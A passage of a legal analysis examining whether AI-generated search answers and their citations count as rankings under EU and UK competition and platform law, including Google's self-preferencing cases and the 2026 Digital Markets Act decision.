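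One test of this is a libel suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over statements that its AI tools generated. Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That requirement is hard to apply to generated text, since the software has no state of mind and it may be that no employee saw the sentence before the user did. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational", and its subtitle refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". For private individuals, the Supreme Court lets states set a lower standard so long as they require some fault, so a small travel business might find it easier to sue than a famous activist.

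The arguments a provider makes against a neutrality duty can therefore help someone who sues it for libel. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote the Ohio court's description of a results page as Google's own expressive product. The provider could reply that an answer only relays its sources, but that makes it a conduit, and a duty to treat those sources fairly then looks natural. It could also say that the output is not speech because no human meant it, but it would then face product-liability claims like those that went ahead in *Garcia*, with no First Amendment defence of its own.

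This is a serious burden, but providers can live with it. Newspapers have both editorial freedom and liability for what they print, and an answer engine could accept the same terms. Publishers are more likely to be hurt by how a provider reduces the risk. It might stop citing forum threads and small sites whose claims it can't easily check, and rely on airlines and large newspapers instead. Avoiding libel would be a respectable reason to do this, so a regulator enforcing equal treatment would have to decide whether an engine may consider the risk of a lawsuit when it chooses its sources.

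## Whether a generated answer counts as a ranking in law

A search company cannot rely on the First Amendment in the EU or the UK. Its simplest defence there is that neutrality duties apply to rankings, and a generated answer isn't one. Whether that defence works depends on how each law defines "ranking". EU legislators wrote separate definitions into several laws, all before answer engines were common.

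### How EU law defines ranking

The earliest definition of ranking is in Article 2(8) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), the Platform-to-Business Regulation. For search engines, ranking means "the relevance given to search results" as the provider presents, organises or communicates them, whatever technology it uses. For marketplaces and app stores, it means the "relative prominence" of the goods and services on offer. A recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret an EU law but imposes no duties, lists some of the means of ranking, such as sequencing by algorithm, ratings, reviews and "visual highlights, or other saliency tools". Ranking therefore covers more than order, so an engine that prints one link in a large coloured box and another in small type has ranked them, even if they sit side by side. British law contains the same definition, published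 as *Article 2 Definitions* on the official UK legislation site.

Article 2(22) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) extends this wording to social networks, video-sharing sites and virtual assistants, and applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated". Unlike the older law, the Act also defines search results, in Article 2(23), as "any information in any format" that an engine returns in response to a query, including text, speech, paid results and "a direct answer".

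Consumer law defines ranking more narrowly. In the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, it means "the relative prominence given to products", as a trader presents them. An amendment reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 3 Amendments to Directive 2005/29/EC* added this definition. Products include services and digital content, so a flight qualifies and a newspaper article might, but a forum thread is unlikely to. The definition supports rules on honest selling. According to *Rules regarding the ranking of search results*, from the Dutch consumer and competition authority (ACM), failing to disclose that a business has paid for a higher position is always a misleading practice.

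The Digital Services Act regulates "recommender systems" instead. Article 3(s) defines these as automated systems that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information, including in response to a user's search, or that otherwise determine the "relative order or prominence" of what it displays. Choosing which pages to cite fits that description well, whether or not a cited page counts as a "result". But the definition refers only to online platforms, which store what their users post and distribute it to the public, as a social network does. The Act treats search engines as a separate category. Read literally, the duty on platforms to explain their recommender systems therefore doesn't apply to an answer engine. A second duty, to offer an option without profiling, does apply to very large search engines that use recommender systems, so the drafters evidently thought that search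 engines could have them.

| Law | What the provider ranks | Whose ranking | Is one result enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Art. 2(8) | Search results; goods and services on marketplaces | Search engines and intermediation services of any size | Not stated |
| Digital Markets Act, Art. 2(22) | Search results, including direct answers; goods and services on other listed services | Gatekeepers' designated services | Yes, expressly |
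| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Art. 2(m) | Products | Traders | Not stated |
| Digital Services Act, Art. 3(s) (recommender system) | Information | Online platforms | Yes, since suggesting one item is enough |

### The argument that an answer ranks its sources

The Lisbon answer arguably ranks pages under these definitions. Ranking is the relevance that an engine gives to search results as it presents them, and a page that the answer cites is a search result. By citing four pages in a particular order and leaving out 46, the engine gives some pages more relevance than others.

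The claim about what ranking means comes almost straight from the statutes. Its main limit is the phrase "as presented, organised or communicated". If a page's low internal score changes nothing that users see, its ranking has probably not changed in the legal sense. A publisher whose page was not among the ten passed to the model would have to complain about the effect on the answer, not the score. The Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preferencing also covers some earlier steps, namely "related indexing and crawling".

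Google could dispute that citing a page gives that page relevance. Its models look for supporting pages while they write, so a citation may show only that a page supports a particular sentence. The order of the citations may follow the order of the sentences. If the Lisbon answer opens with advice on when to book, the newspaper is cited first, although nobody judged it the best page for the query.

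This describes some systems accurately, but it isn't a strong legal argument. The definitions apply whatever technology the provider uses, and the user still sees some pages and not others. The best evidence is the single-result clause in the Digital Markets Act. When an engine shows one result, there is nothing to put in order, so the drafters must have thought that picking one item and leaving out the rest was ranking. Recital 52 of the Act also lists linking among the forms of prominence that count.

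The Platform-to-Business Regulation gives a provider a slightly stronger argument that omitting a website is not ranking, because Article 5(4) distinguishes between altering "the ranking order" and delisting a website. But the article is headed "Ranking", and the matching recital refers to delisting a site "from a ranking", so a court would probably give the distinction little weight.

### The objection that the text is new content

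A provider's strongest argument is against the claim that a cited page is a search result. It can argue that a search result is something the engine found, whereas the engine wrote the answer itself, using the cited pages as source material and linking to them as footnotes. On this view, the engine returned only one result, its own text, and ranked nobody. The Ohio appeals court's description of a Google results page as "curation and synthesis" lends support to this argument.

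Under the Digital Markets Act, the objection fails if it is meant to show that the text is not a search result. Article 2(23) doesn't require a result to come from someone else, and it lists a direct answer as an example. But this doesn't help the publisher if the whole answer is a single result, because its ranking is then its place on the page compared with the other results, and the forum thread is only a part of it. The publisher needs each citation to be a result as well.

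The same wording probably covers the links cited in a generated answer, since a title and a link are information that the engine returned in response to the query. The definition also includes items embedded in organic results, so one result can contain others. But the drafters finished in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and by "direct answer" they probably meant things like the short extract that Google sometimes shows above its list. Such an extract comes from one page, whereas a generated answer mixes several and may contain no sentence that can be traced to a single source. A court could plausibly hold that the text is a result and the links are mere references. That would leave publishers without protection in the part of the page where most of them now lose their visitors.

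The position is nearly the reverse under the Platform-to-Business Regulation. It defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns "results in any format". One recital calls for a technology-neutral reading that includes voice requests, but the recitals otherwise discuss the ranking of websites. A link to a website that the engine picked from its index fits easily, but a sentence that the model composed does not, unless "any format" is read very broadly. The older law therefore suits publishers' complaints about links, while the newer one also suits businesses' complaints about the text.

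According to the CMA, Google offered during the UK consultation to publish an account of how AI Overviews and AI Mode present "search results" fairly. The offer was not a legal admission, but it would be awkward for Google to argue elsewhere that the citations in its overviews are not search results.

A company could also object that its service isn't an intermediary, because its software writes its own text. The Digital Services Act treats search engines as intermediaries, meaning businesses that handle other people's information. The European Commission rejected this objection, at least for a service that also searches the web, when it designated ChatGPT as a search engine. That designation doesn't settle whether any particular answer ranks anything.

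### What the UK requirement covers

The CMA avoided much of this dispute by naming AI features in the Fair Ranking requirement. Paragraph 2 of the CMA's notice applies the requirement to:

- the ranking and presentation of organic results, including web pages, images and videos
- the ranking and presentation of organic results within AI features
- the ranking of organic results relative to AI features and other search features

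The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* apply the requirement to organic results inside boxes such as People Also Ask and Top Stories. They also apply it to organic results inside generated content, where the ranking "may be technically distinct from the ranking of other organic search results". Google therefore can't avoid the requirement by arguing that a separate retrieval system chose the pages. But the notes are not binding, and Google may take another approach if it can show the CMA that it complies.

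The wording on AI features leaves a gap. The requirement covers both ranking and presentation inside an answer, but only ranking for an ordinary result's place relative to the answer. Google must use fair criteria to decide whether the comparison site's link appears above or below the AI Overview, but the overview's height, which may push the link off the screen, looks like a matter of presentation. OpenAttribution's *CMA Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), a consultation response, raised this problem for publishers that opt out of AI features. They would appear only in the list, and a tall answer could harm them as much as a demotion would. The response asked the CMA to cover such effects, but the final text of the requirement doesn't expressly do so.

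The UK requirement doesn't cover advertising. If an airline pays to appear in the Lisbon answer, the rule doesn't apply to its placement, whereas the EU definition of search results includes paid ones. The CMA reasoned in its consultation document that one set of principles would not suit both adverts and unpaid results, because adverts depend partly on bids, and that it had few specific examples of adverts being ranked unfairly. Several businesses replied that users increasingly can't tell adverts from unpaid results, but the CMA kept the exclusion.

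The notice doesn't define "ranking" or "organic search result". In its investigation of Google's market position, the CMA described organic results as "based on Google's web index and rankings". That description fits a cited page but not text that a model writes, so the UK requirement protects the pages cited in an answer much more clearly than it protects businesses that the answer only mentions.

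### A source that shaped the wording but is not shown

An engine can use a page without linking to it. OpenAttribution gave the example of an AI Overview that draws on five sources and cites two. It argued that neither of the CMA's relevant rules explicitly covers the choice of which sources to cite, and asked which one governs it. The CMA's final decision doesn't address this directly.

The requirement is better read as covering the three missing sources. Paragraph 4 of the notice applies the duty to "any decision related to the matters set out in paragraph 2", and deciding which two of the five pages get a link is surely a decision related to the ranking and presentation of results in the answer. A literal reading would leave out the missing sources, because a page that doesn't appear in the answer is not an organic result "within" it. But Google could then exclude every publisher that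 had sued it and still comply by treating the rest equally.

Even on the better reading, a publisher is protected only against being left out for bad reasons. For a right to credit, it would have to rely on a separate rule, the Publisher Conduct Requirement of 3 June 2026, under which Google must take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in search and give users a clear way to reach it. The newspaper would naturally complain about attribution if the model used its advice on when to book and cited nobody, and about fair ranking if Google withheld the link because the newspaper had taken it to court.

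To prove the attribution claim, the newspaper has to show that its page influenced the text, and an unusual mistake that appears in both would help. To prove the ranking claim, it has to show why Google left the newspaper out, which is much harder to see from outside the company.

### Five hard cases

**Four ordered citations.** The Lisbon answer cites the airline, the comparison site, the newspaper and the forum thread, in that order. This is the easiest case because each citation is a link that the engine selected and placed. The Digital Markets Act, the Platform-to-Business Regulation and the UK requirement should therefore all apply, subject to the objection about new content. Display counts as well as order. If a desktop page shows three of the links and hides the forum thread behind a button, the engine has given the thread less prominence, which is the sort of difference that "visual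 highlights" and "saliency tools" describe. Consumer law, however, covers only the links that lead to products.

An answer may name products without linking to them, as in "Airline A is usually cheapest, and Airline B has more departures." There is a fair argument that this sentence ranks the airlines under the Digital Markets Act, since it is information returned in response to a query and it puts one airline ahead of another. Consumer law fits at least as well, because prominence among products doesn't depend on links. If Airline A paid for the first mention, the provider should disclose it.

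The other rules are hard to apply here. The answer shows no website, which is a problem under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, and it contains no obvious organic result for the UK requirement to protect. A provider that removed every citation but kept the recommendations would make its answers harder to check and weaken the case that the UK rule covers them. The attribution duty limits how far Google could go in removing citations, but it protects the pages the text draws on, and Airline B may not have written any of them.

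The model may answer a question such as "Is Lisbon warm in March?" from its training alone, without searching. If the user asks in Google Search, the reply is still a direct answer to a search query, so it is a search result under the Digital Markets Act. The definition of a search engine describes the service as a whole, so Google Search remains one even when it doesn't retrieve pages for a particular question. But the answer ranks no pages, because the engine retrieved none. It can rank only what it names, so an answer that says "yes, usually" contains no ranking.

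In the UK, the duty on results within the answer does not apply, because the text contains no result from Google's index. The duty on the list's position relative to the answer still applies. The main difficulty is proving where an uncited answer came from. It may come from training, or the engine may have searched without showing its sources, and a user can't tell which. A provider would have some incentive to say it came from training.

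A chatbot that never searches the web isn't a search engine under the EU definitions, because it doesn't let users search "in principle, all websites". A duty that applies only to search engines therefore wouldn't bind its provider.

If the engine answers the traveller's question about where to book with a single site, the Digital Markets Act expressly covers that answer. A provider bound by the older 2019 regulation might argue that legislators added the Act's single-result clause in 2022 because the 2019 wording didn't cover single results, but the clause may equally have clarified what the law already meant. The 2019 definition for search engines also refers to "relevance", which an engine can give to one result. The test for marketplaces is instead "relative prominence", which seems to need at least two things to compare. The consumer-law definition also uses "relative prominence", so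 it fits a single recommendation less well.

Under the UK rule, if the recommendation has a link, Google has chosen one organic result over others and must have used objective criteria to do so. If it has no link, the case has the same weakness as that of the unlinked airlines. The duty matters most to publishers when the answer makes a single recommendation, because a publisher ranked second gets nothing.

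A search engine may face a complaint for placing its own AI-generated answer above everyone's links, whichever sources the answer cites. Under the Digital Markets Act, both the answer and the links are search results, so deciding which goes on top is ranking. Whether that amounts to self-preferencing also depends on whether the AI answer is a separate service of the provider, which the definition of ranking doesn't settle.

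The UK requirement expressly obliges Google to apply objective criteria when it decides where organic results go relative to an AI Overview. This may be the most valuable part of the UK rule for publishers, because nearly all the lost clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment came from overviews at the top of the page. However, nothing in the rule stops Google from concluding, on objective criteria, that the overview belongs there. The Platform-to-Business Regulation helps publishers less, because its recitals concern the ranking of websites against one another, and an overview pushes all of them down together.

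### Which services the duties bind

These definitions matter only for services that the laws cover. All the instruments cover Google Search, and in the UK this coverage includes its AI features. The CMA's *SMS Decision Notice* lists AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of Google Search because Google returns them through its search infrastructure. Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations*, a law firm's note, reports that Google agreed they are "deeply embedded within the Search infrastructure".

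Google's Gemini assistant is outside the UK regime, even though it could give much the same answer to the Lisbon question. The CMA has promised to keep the exclusion under review, and would consult publicly before deciding whether to add Gemini. OpenAttribution objected that AI Mode already resembles Gemini more than it resembles a results page, and proposed that the rule cover any feature that answers queries from content crawled for search. The CMA kept its product list, but said the requirement will apply to further AI features that Google builds into search. The rule would still not cover a feature that Google moved from search to Gemini until the CMA changed the list.

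In the EU, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The category covers search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March, according to Search Engine Journal. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which counts as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web. Before the decision, a Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* gave a simpler reason, that "it can redirect you to a website". The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built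 into a social network, such as Grok.

The user figure covers only search, and most people's use of ChatGPT involves no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's different functions. They think the ordinary chat function might still come within the rules as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it does not, an answer written from training alone would fall outside the designation, and the legal status of an answer to the same Lisbon question could depend on whether the model searched.

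The designation is also useful evidence of ChatGPT's status under other laws. The 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation defines a search engine in nearly the same words as the Digital Services Act and has no size threshold for search engines, so if ChatGPT is a search engine under one, it is very likely a search engine under the other. The Digital Markets Act uses the Platform-to-Business Regulation's definition.

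But the designation doesn't bring a duty of neutrality or prevent OpenAI from favouring a partner's flights. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must, by January 2027, assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, fundamental rights, elections or public security. It will also face outside audits and data requests from researchers, and can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if it breaks the rules.

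Suppose ChatGPT stops citing a travel comparison site because the site's owner sued OpenAI. If the Digital Markets Act's ranking rule applied, the owner would have a direct complaint, because gatekeepers must rank on fair and non-discriminatory conditions. Under the Digital Services Act, excluding one such site is not a systemic risk. A pattern of excluding many news sites might be, because media pluralism is one of the interests OpenAI must consider. OpenAI would then have to assess and reduce the risk, but it would not have to restore any particular site.

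No stand-alone chatbot appears to be subject to the Digital Markets Act. The Commission's first gatekeeper designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistant, and on 4 September 2026 Vermeulen and Lemoine described a designation of ChatGPT as a future possibility. The Act's list of core platform services does not include generative AI, so the Commission would have to cover a chatbot under another category, most obviously search engines.

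Size would not be the main obstacle to designating OpenAI under the Digital Markets Act for ChatGPT search. The Act presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and ChatGPT search far exceeds the end-user threshold. The company must also have a turnover of €7.5 billion in the EU or a market value of €75 billion, and OpenAI's value is well above that. But the Act presumes an entrenched position only after three financial years above the user thresholds, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in late 2024. The Commission can still designate a company that misses a threshold if an investigation finds that the company has an entrenched position or foreseeably will.

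It could also treat a chatbot as a virtual assistant, which the Act defines as software that processes requests or questions and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls devices. A chatbot that books the Lisbon flight fits this definition much better than one that only describes the flight. The category would affect who is protected. For a search engine, ranking covers all search results, including the forum thread. For a virtual assistant, it covers only goods and services offered through the assistant, so the airline would probably have a claim but the forum's owner would not.

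## Favouring the provider's own services

Even if the law treats a generated answer as a ranking, a publisher still has to show that the ranking was unfair. Every search company lists some of its own pages, and users often want them. Courts and regulators have spent more than fifteen years working out when a company's preference for its own services becomes unlawful, in disputes over the boxes on Google's results page that show shopping offers, maps, hotels and football scores.

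### Google Shopping

Foundem, the price-comparison site whose fall in Google's rankings started the search neutrality movement, complained to the European Commission in 2009. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison service, at first called Froogle. An internal Google document from 2006 contains the remark that Froogle "simply doesn't work". From 2008 Google showed its service's results in a box with pictures and prices, at or near the top of the page, while rival comparison sites could appear only as plain links. Google's algorithms also tended to push those links down, partly because comparison sites copy much of their text from shops, but Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page.

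Few users look past the first page of search results. The Commission calculated that the ten results on that page drew about 95% of clicks, and that the first result on the second page drew about 1%. It also found that traffic to some rivals fell suddenly, by 85% in the UK and by up to 92% in Germany.

A search engine may demote pages with copied text, and it may show products in a richer format. Google did both, but it exempted its own service from the demotions and kept rivals out of that format. The Commission treated this combination as an abuse of Google's dominant position in search.

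In November 2021 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the fine in case T-612/17. It reasoned that a general search engine is valuable because it is open to everyone's pages, so it was abnormal for a dominant one to reserve the best display for itself. Comparison sites depended on traffic from Google, users mostly clicked near the top, and the sites could not replace the visitors they lost. Rivals could not appear in the box even if their pages were more relevant than Google's. In Phillips-Brown's terms, ownership had overridden relevance, and the judges could see this without deciding which shopping site was best. They annulled one part of the decision because the Commission had not shown harm to competition among general search engines.

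The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal, C-48/22 P, in September 2024, but held that a dominant company does not break competition law merely by treating its own products better than its rivals'. It does so only if, in the circumstances, it also departs from normal competition and its conduct could restrict competition.

The Commission ordered Google to position and display rivals' services by the same processes and methods as its own, but left the redesign of the page to the company. Google kept the box and let rivals bid for places in it, with its own shopping service bidding against them as a separate unit. According to PPC Land's account of a later Commission decision, only comparison services may bid in the current auction. A shop that wants to appear sends its products to a comparison service and pays it, and the service chooses which offers to bid on. Some ads lead to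 the comparison service itself, but they fill an insignificant fraction of the places.

Rivals therefore got into the box largely by becoming advertising agents for shops, which was not the business most of them had complained about losing. Google maintains that the remedy worked, and it told a tribunal that it had acted to end the anticompetitive practices, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. But on 18 July 2026 a Stockholm court awarded damages to the payments company Klarna over harm to comparison shopping, and PPC Land reported in its headline that the court had found the abuse "never stopped".

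### The FTC inquiry and Streetmap

Authorities in the United States and England looked at similar behaviour and found nothing unlawful. The US Federal Trade Commission, which closed its search-bias inquiry in January 2013 by a unanimous vote, focused on Google's purpose. It accepted that Google mainly wanted to serve users better, which made rivals' losses weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a better product also takes business from competitors. The European Commission examined whether Google applied the same rules to its own service as to others, a test that the same conduct could fail even if it passed the FTC's.

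Google had also copied reviews and other material from specialised sites into its own services, and some sites said the only alternative it offered them was to leave its search results altogether. The American inquiry did lead Google to promise that sites could opt out of the copying and stay in the results. The control that Google began testing in June 2026 offers publishers much the same choice for AI answers.

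In England, the online map company Streetmap sued over a box that Google introduced in 2007. When a query looked like a request for a place, Google showed a clickable picture from Google Maps at the top of the page and no other company's map. Mr Justice Roth dismissed the claim in the High Court in February 2016. He held that Streetmap had to show an appreciable effect on competition among online maps, and found that the box had no such effect. He also held that the box was justified in any case, because users benefited from seeing a map at once and Streetmap's proposed alternatives were impractical.

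*Streetmap* is a useful precedent for the provider of an answer engine, which could argue with some merit that it has no practical way to mix rivals' answers into its own. But the court applied competition law, under which a claimant has to prove effects and a defendant can plead justification. Such cases are slow. Almost 15 years passed between Foundem's complaint and the final judgment, and Google changed its results page many times in between.

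### The decision of 23 July 2026

The Digital Markets Act replaced much of this inquiry with Article 6(5), a flat ban on self-preferencing by gatekeepers. The European Commission announced the first fine for breaking that rule, €460 million, in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), along with a separate €430 million fine over Google's app store. The self-preferencing decision, the Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), concerns Google's treatment of its shopping, flight, train, hotel, local-place, map, translation, sports and games services.

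According to PPC Land, the Commission has to establish three things:

- Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine, or additional to it, and that it ranks among the search results, embeds in them or displays beside them.
- Other companies offer similar services, which Google also ranks there.
- Google treats its own service more favourably.

Most of the argument was about what counts as a distinct service. The Commission started from the legal definition of a search engine, which lets people search, in principle, all websites. A unit on the results page can become a distinct service because of what it lets users do. When users want to buy or book something, this happens once they can filter, interact with and compare competing offers on commercial terms, with a view to starting a transaction. Google's hotel unit fits this description because it has a map with pins, a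 calendar for check-in and check-out dates, a selector for up to six guests, and filters such as "city centre". For other queries, a unit becomes a distinct service once users can do things on the page that are unrelated to searching the internet, such as translating a phrase or playing a game.

A unit can also become a distinct service because of where its content comes from. Google fills its sports pane mostly with data licensed from a specific group of suppliers, rather than by searching websites at large. Sports sites such as Kicker.de and lequipe.fr get ordinary links. The solitaire game that appears for a search such as "play solitaire" is a more extreme case. Google's own programmers wrote it, so it comes from neither a crawled website nor a data feed.

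Alphabet, Google's parent company, objected that the Act allows search results in any format, and that the phrase about searching all websites only sets a minimum for being a search engine. It also argued that crawling is only one way to collect data and works badly for some kinds. The Commission agreed about format but rejected Alphabet's conclusion. This is the weakest part of its reasoning, because many direct answers that people have long expected from a search engine, such as exchange rates and weather forecasts, plausibly come from licensed data too, and might all be separate services on the Commission's approach. The Commission can reply that offering a separate service is lawful, and that Google breaks the rule only by favouring that service over similar ones.

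The Commission interpreted similarity broadly, comparing the tasks and functions of services. Alphabet wanted to count only services that users would accept as alternatives, which is how competition authorities usually define a market. To assess favourable treatment, the Commission considered how often a service appears, how much information Google shows for it, whether it gets pictures or a featured unit, and what users can do with it on the page. It also held that Google treats rivals unequally if, without justification, it makes them become business partners to get the same prominence, because this turns them into suppliers to Google's own service. On that reasoning, the shopping box that Google opened to rivals after 2017 was itself a comparison service that Google favoured.

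Alphabet complained that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rivals, suppliers or users. The Commission replied that it didn't need any. The Act applies whatever the effects on a particular market, and the gatekeeper must show that it complies. In an AI case, publishers would therefore need something like Agarwal and Sen's experiment to win damages, but not to establish a breach. *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (Euronews, 2026) reports that several of Google's competitors were already preparing to claim damages.

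The fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover, far below the 10% the Act allows. The Commission was lenient mainly because this was among the first decisions under the Act. The order to change the page probably matters much more to Google than the fine.

### How the test might apply to generated answers

The Commission made no finding about AI Overviews or AI Mode, so the application that follows is inference from its reasoning.

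If an answer cites a YouTube video, Google would struggle to deny that YouTube is a separate service, because the Commission has designated it as a core platform service and other video sites do similar things. The dispute would be about whether YouTube was treated favourably. A large number of YouTube citations proves little by itself, since YouTube has so many videos. Google argued in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) that other search engines rank YouTube "equally if not more prominently". Foundem's supporters made the same kind of comparison when they pointed to Yahoo, and it is no better as proof when Google makes it.

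Differences in display are easier to establish. If the answer plays a YouTube video in place but gives a rival's video only a text link, users see less of the rival's video and can do less with it, and the Commission counts both as differences in prominence. A difference in retrieval might also count. For example, Google could give its model full transcripts of YouTube videos but only the titles of everyone else's. An outsider would find this very hard to detect.

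The flight-booking unit in the London to Lisbon example is the simplest case. The Commission has already found that Google favours its flight service, and moving the unit from beside the answer to inside it should make no legal difference.

The question is harder if there is no separate unit. In a conversation with AI Mode, a traveller could type "only morning flights, with a bag" and get a shorter list of fares with a link to book, filtering and comparing offers without using buttons or a calendar. Google could argue that this is just another search, since people have always narrowed searches by adding words. The Commission judges a service by its functions, so it might well reject that argument, at least where the engine processes live offers and doesn't just summarise web pages.

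If airlines supply those live fares under contract, the reasoning on the sports pane is also relevant, because an answer that draws mostly on a selected group of suppliers does not come from searching all websites. But most answers would combine fares from a feed with advice from crawled pages on when to book. The fares might take up a tenth of the words and supply nearly all of the value, so it is unclear how to decide which source predominates. A provider could also add a few crawled pages so that its answer no longer counted as drawing mostly on selected suppliers.

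News licensing raises the same problem. If Google paid a dozen newspapers and based its news answers mainly on their articles, it would be using a pre-selected pool, and other newspapers could argue that it was running a separate news service. A provider that pays for content might therefore face stricter duties than one that uses content from the open web for free, which is an odd result for publishers who want to be paid.

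Text that a model generates without a search is closer to the solitaire game, because Google's own software produces it. Translation is a good precedent, since the Commission counts it as a separate service and a language model can translate a phrase without looking anything up. An answer to "Is Lisbon warm in March?" is less clear. It gives the user information but nothing to do, so the argument that it is a separate service would have to rest on where the text came from. Google could reply that the model learned from crawled websites and that a direct answer is still a search result.

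A publisher might even claim that the whole AI Overview is a service that Google favours by putting it above everyone's links. The main obstacle is identifying a similar service that Google also ranks. Other answer engines do the same job, but they usually write an answer only when someone asks a question, so there is no page for Google to rank. A newspaper's guide to booking flights is a page Google can rank, and it does part of the same job. But if explaining something is enough to make a service similar, much of the web is similar to an AI Overview, and a duty of equal prominence would come close to a ban on putting answers first. The Commission would probably want a narrower principle before imposing such a duty.

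### Google's proposals for its AI features

In its July announcement, the Commission "takes note" of Google's proposals for applying the principles of the decision to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and says its dialogue with Google will continue. It does not describe the proposals, and PPC Land reports that it gave no timeline. The Commission's wording was much stronger on Google's changes for shopping, hotels and flights, which it called substantial progress towards compliance.

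A Frankfurt court came closer to the question of whether an AI answer is a separate service when it ruled against a surgeon who had sued Google over an AI Overview. According to PPC Land, the judges read "separate product" under Article 6(5) narrowly, though they acknowledged that it is unresolved whether such summaries fall within the definition of a search engine. The ruling gave Google some support before the Commission published its broader reasoning, but it does not bind the Commission. The Commission also opened an investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses content for AI. It could address some of the publishers' complaints without settling whether an AI answer is a separate service.

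### What compliance looks like

The Commission let Google choose how to comply. Google's options ranged from giving similar services the same prominence as its own to removing its own services' special prominence. It had 60 days, and failure to comply could lead to periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover.

Google announced its new European layout on 8 September 2026. Foo reported for Reuters, in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, that one specialised search service now appears at the top with full details, followed by two others with less detail. Below them is a carousel of hotels, airlines or restaurants without features such as live prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order. Observers quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2026) said that a unit listing Expedia and other travel sites alongside Google had replaced the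 old one for hotel searches. The new page also has a map of hotels that no longer opens Google Maps when clicked.

Google called the result the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's 29-year history. It said that earlier changes had cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%, and that tests with millions of users showed high dissatisfaction. In a 2024 test that Search Engine Roundtable also describes, people took longer to find hotels and more gave up. Hotels lost more than 10% of their traffic, while traffic to intermediary sites stayed roughly flat. But that test replaced the hotel features with plain links, so it is poor evidence about the new layout, which has features for several companies.

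Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind the warning comes from Google. Google also picked this design from those the Commission allowed, so some of the lost quality may result from that choice. Search Engine Roundtable found it funny that Google measures quality by visits to hotel websites and by the number of searches people need, when its AI features reduce the visits and increase the searches.

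Google's objection that intermediaries gain at the expense of hotels and airlines is better supported, because others made it independently. *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published by the European railway association CER on the day of the decision, warned that Google's solutions could structurally favour intermediaries over businesses that sell directly. A railway's own booking site may not offer a service "similar" to a comparison unit, so equal treatment for comparison sites can leave the railway lower on the page than before.

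It is also unclear whether Google has fully complied. *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports a comparison by the Initiative for Neutral Search of results for "things to do in Brussels". Google's travel advertising carousel was at the top in August 2024 and still there on 26 September 2026, five days after the deadline. The comparison covers only one query and concerns a paid unit. The Commission had said in July that it was still assessing Google's changes to shopping ads and sports results, so the example shows most clearly that the free services changed before the paid ones.

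Favoured treatment would be much harder to remove from the text of a generated answer than from a hotel unit. Google can put three travel sites in a row of boxes, but its own system writes the whole of a generated paragraph. Where the answer contains a booking unit or a video player, the fix is fairly simple, because Google can take the feature out or offer it to rivals. Equal prominence in the text might mean naming several booking services whenever the answer names Google's. That would help the few services named, and Google would still choose which ones.

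### The UK rule

The UK's Fair Ranking requirement also bans Google from favouring its own services. Under paragraph 4.b of the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*, Google must apply "the same, objective criteria" to its own products and services and to equivalent ones from others. The complainant does not have to show a distinct service or lost traffic. "Equivalent" sounds narrower than the EU's "similar", although the CMA has not defined it.

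The main difference is that the UK requirement, according to the CMA's interpretative notes, does not cover the design and presentation of features such as in-set maps and links to Google's specialised services. Google may therefore build a flights unit containing only its own information, with pictures, live prices and a button. It has to use the same objective criteria only when deciding where on the page to put the unit. In the Lisbon example, the comparison site could complain in the UK that Google put the unit above the site's link for a bad reason. In the EU it could also complain that the unit has features its own entry lacks.

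Inside an AI answer, the UK rule is stricter for links than for units. If an answer cites YouTube beside another video site, Google would have to select and display both by the same criteria. If the answer contains Google's flights unit, the exclusion for design probably still applies, so Google could keep rivals out of the unit but would have to justify the unit's position. This reading is also inference, since the notes do not cover units inside generated answers.

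Google says it already complies. It told the CMA that it gives its own content no special treatment in ranking, and that a year-long investigation with access to data, internal documents and engineers had found no evidence of unfairness. It offered to publish a version of its internal Fair Wholepage Composition Policy, which covers how it puts the page together. A month after the CMA imposed the rule, the European Commission found that Google favoured nine of its services. The two findings are compatible because the CMA was looking mainly at how Google ranks ordinary results, while the Commission also counted the pictures, filters and buttons that the UK rule excludes. Google's claim may be entirely true of its list of links and still be of little use to a comparison site concerned about the box above them.

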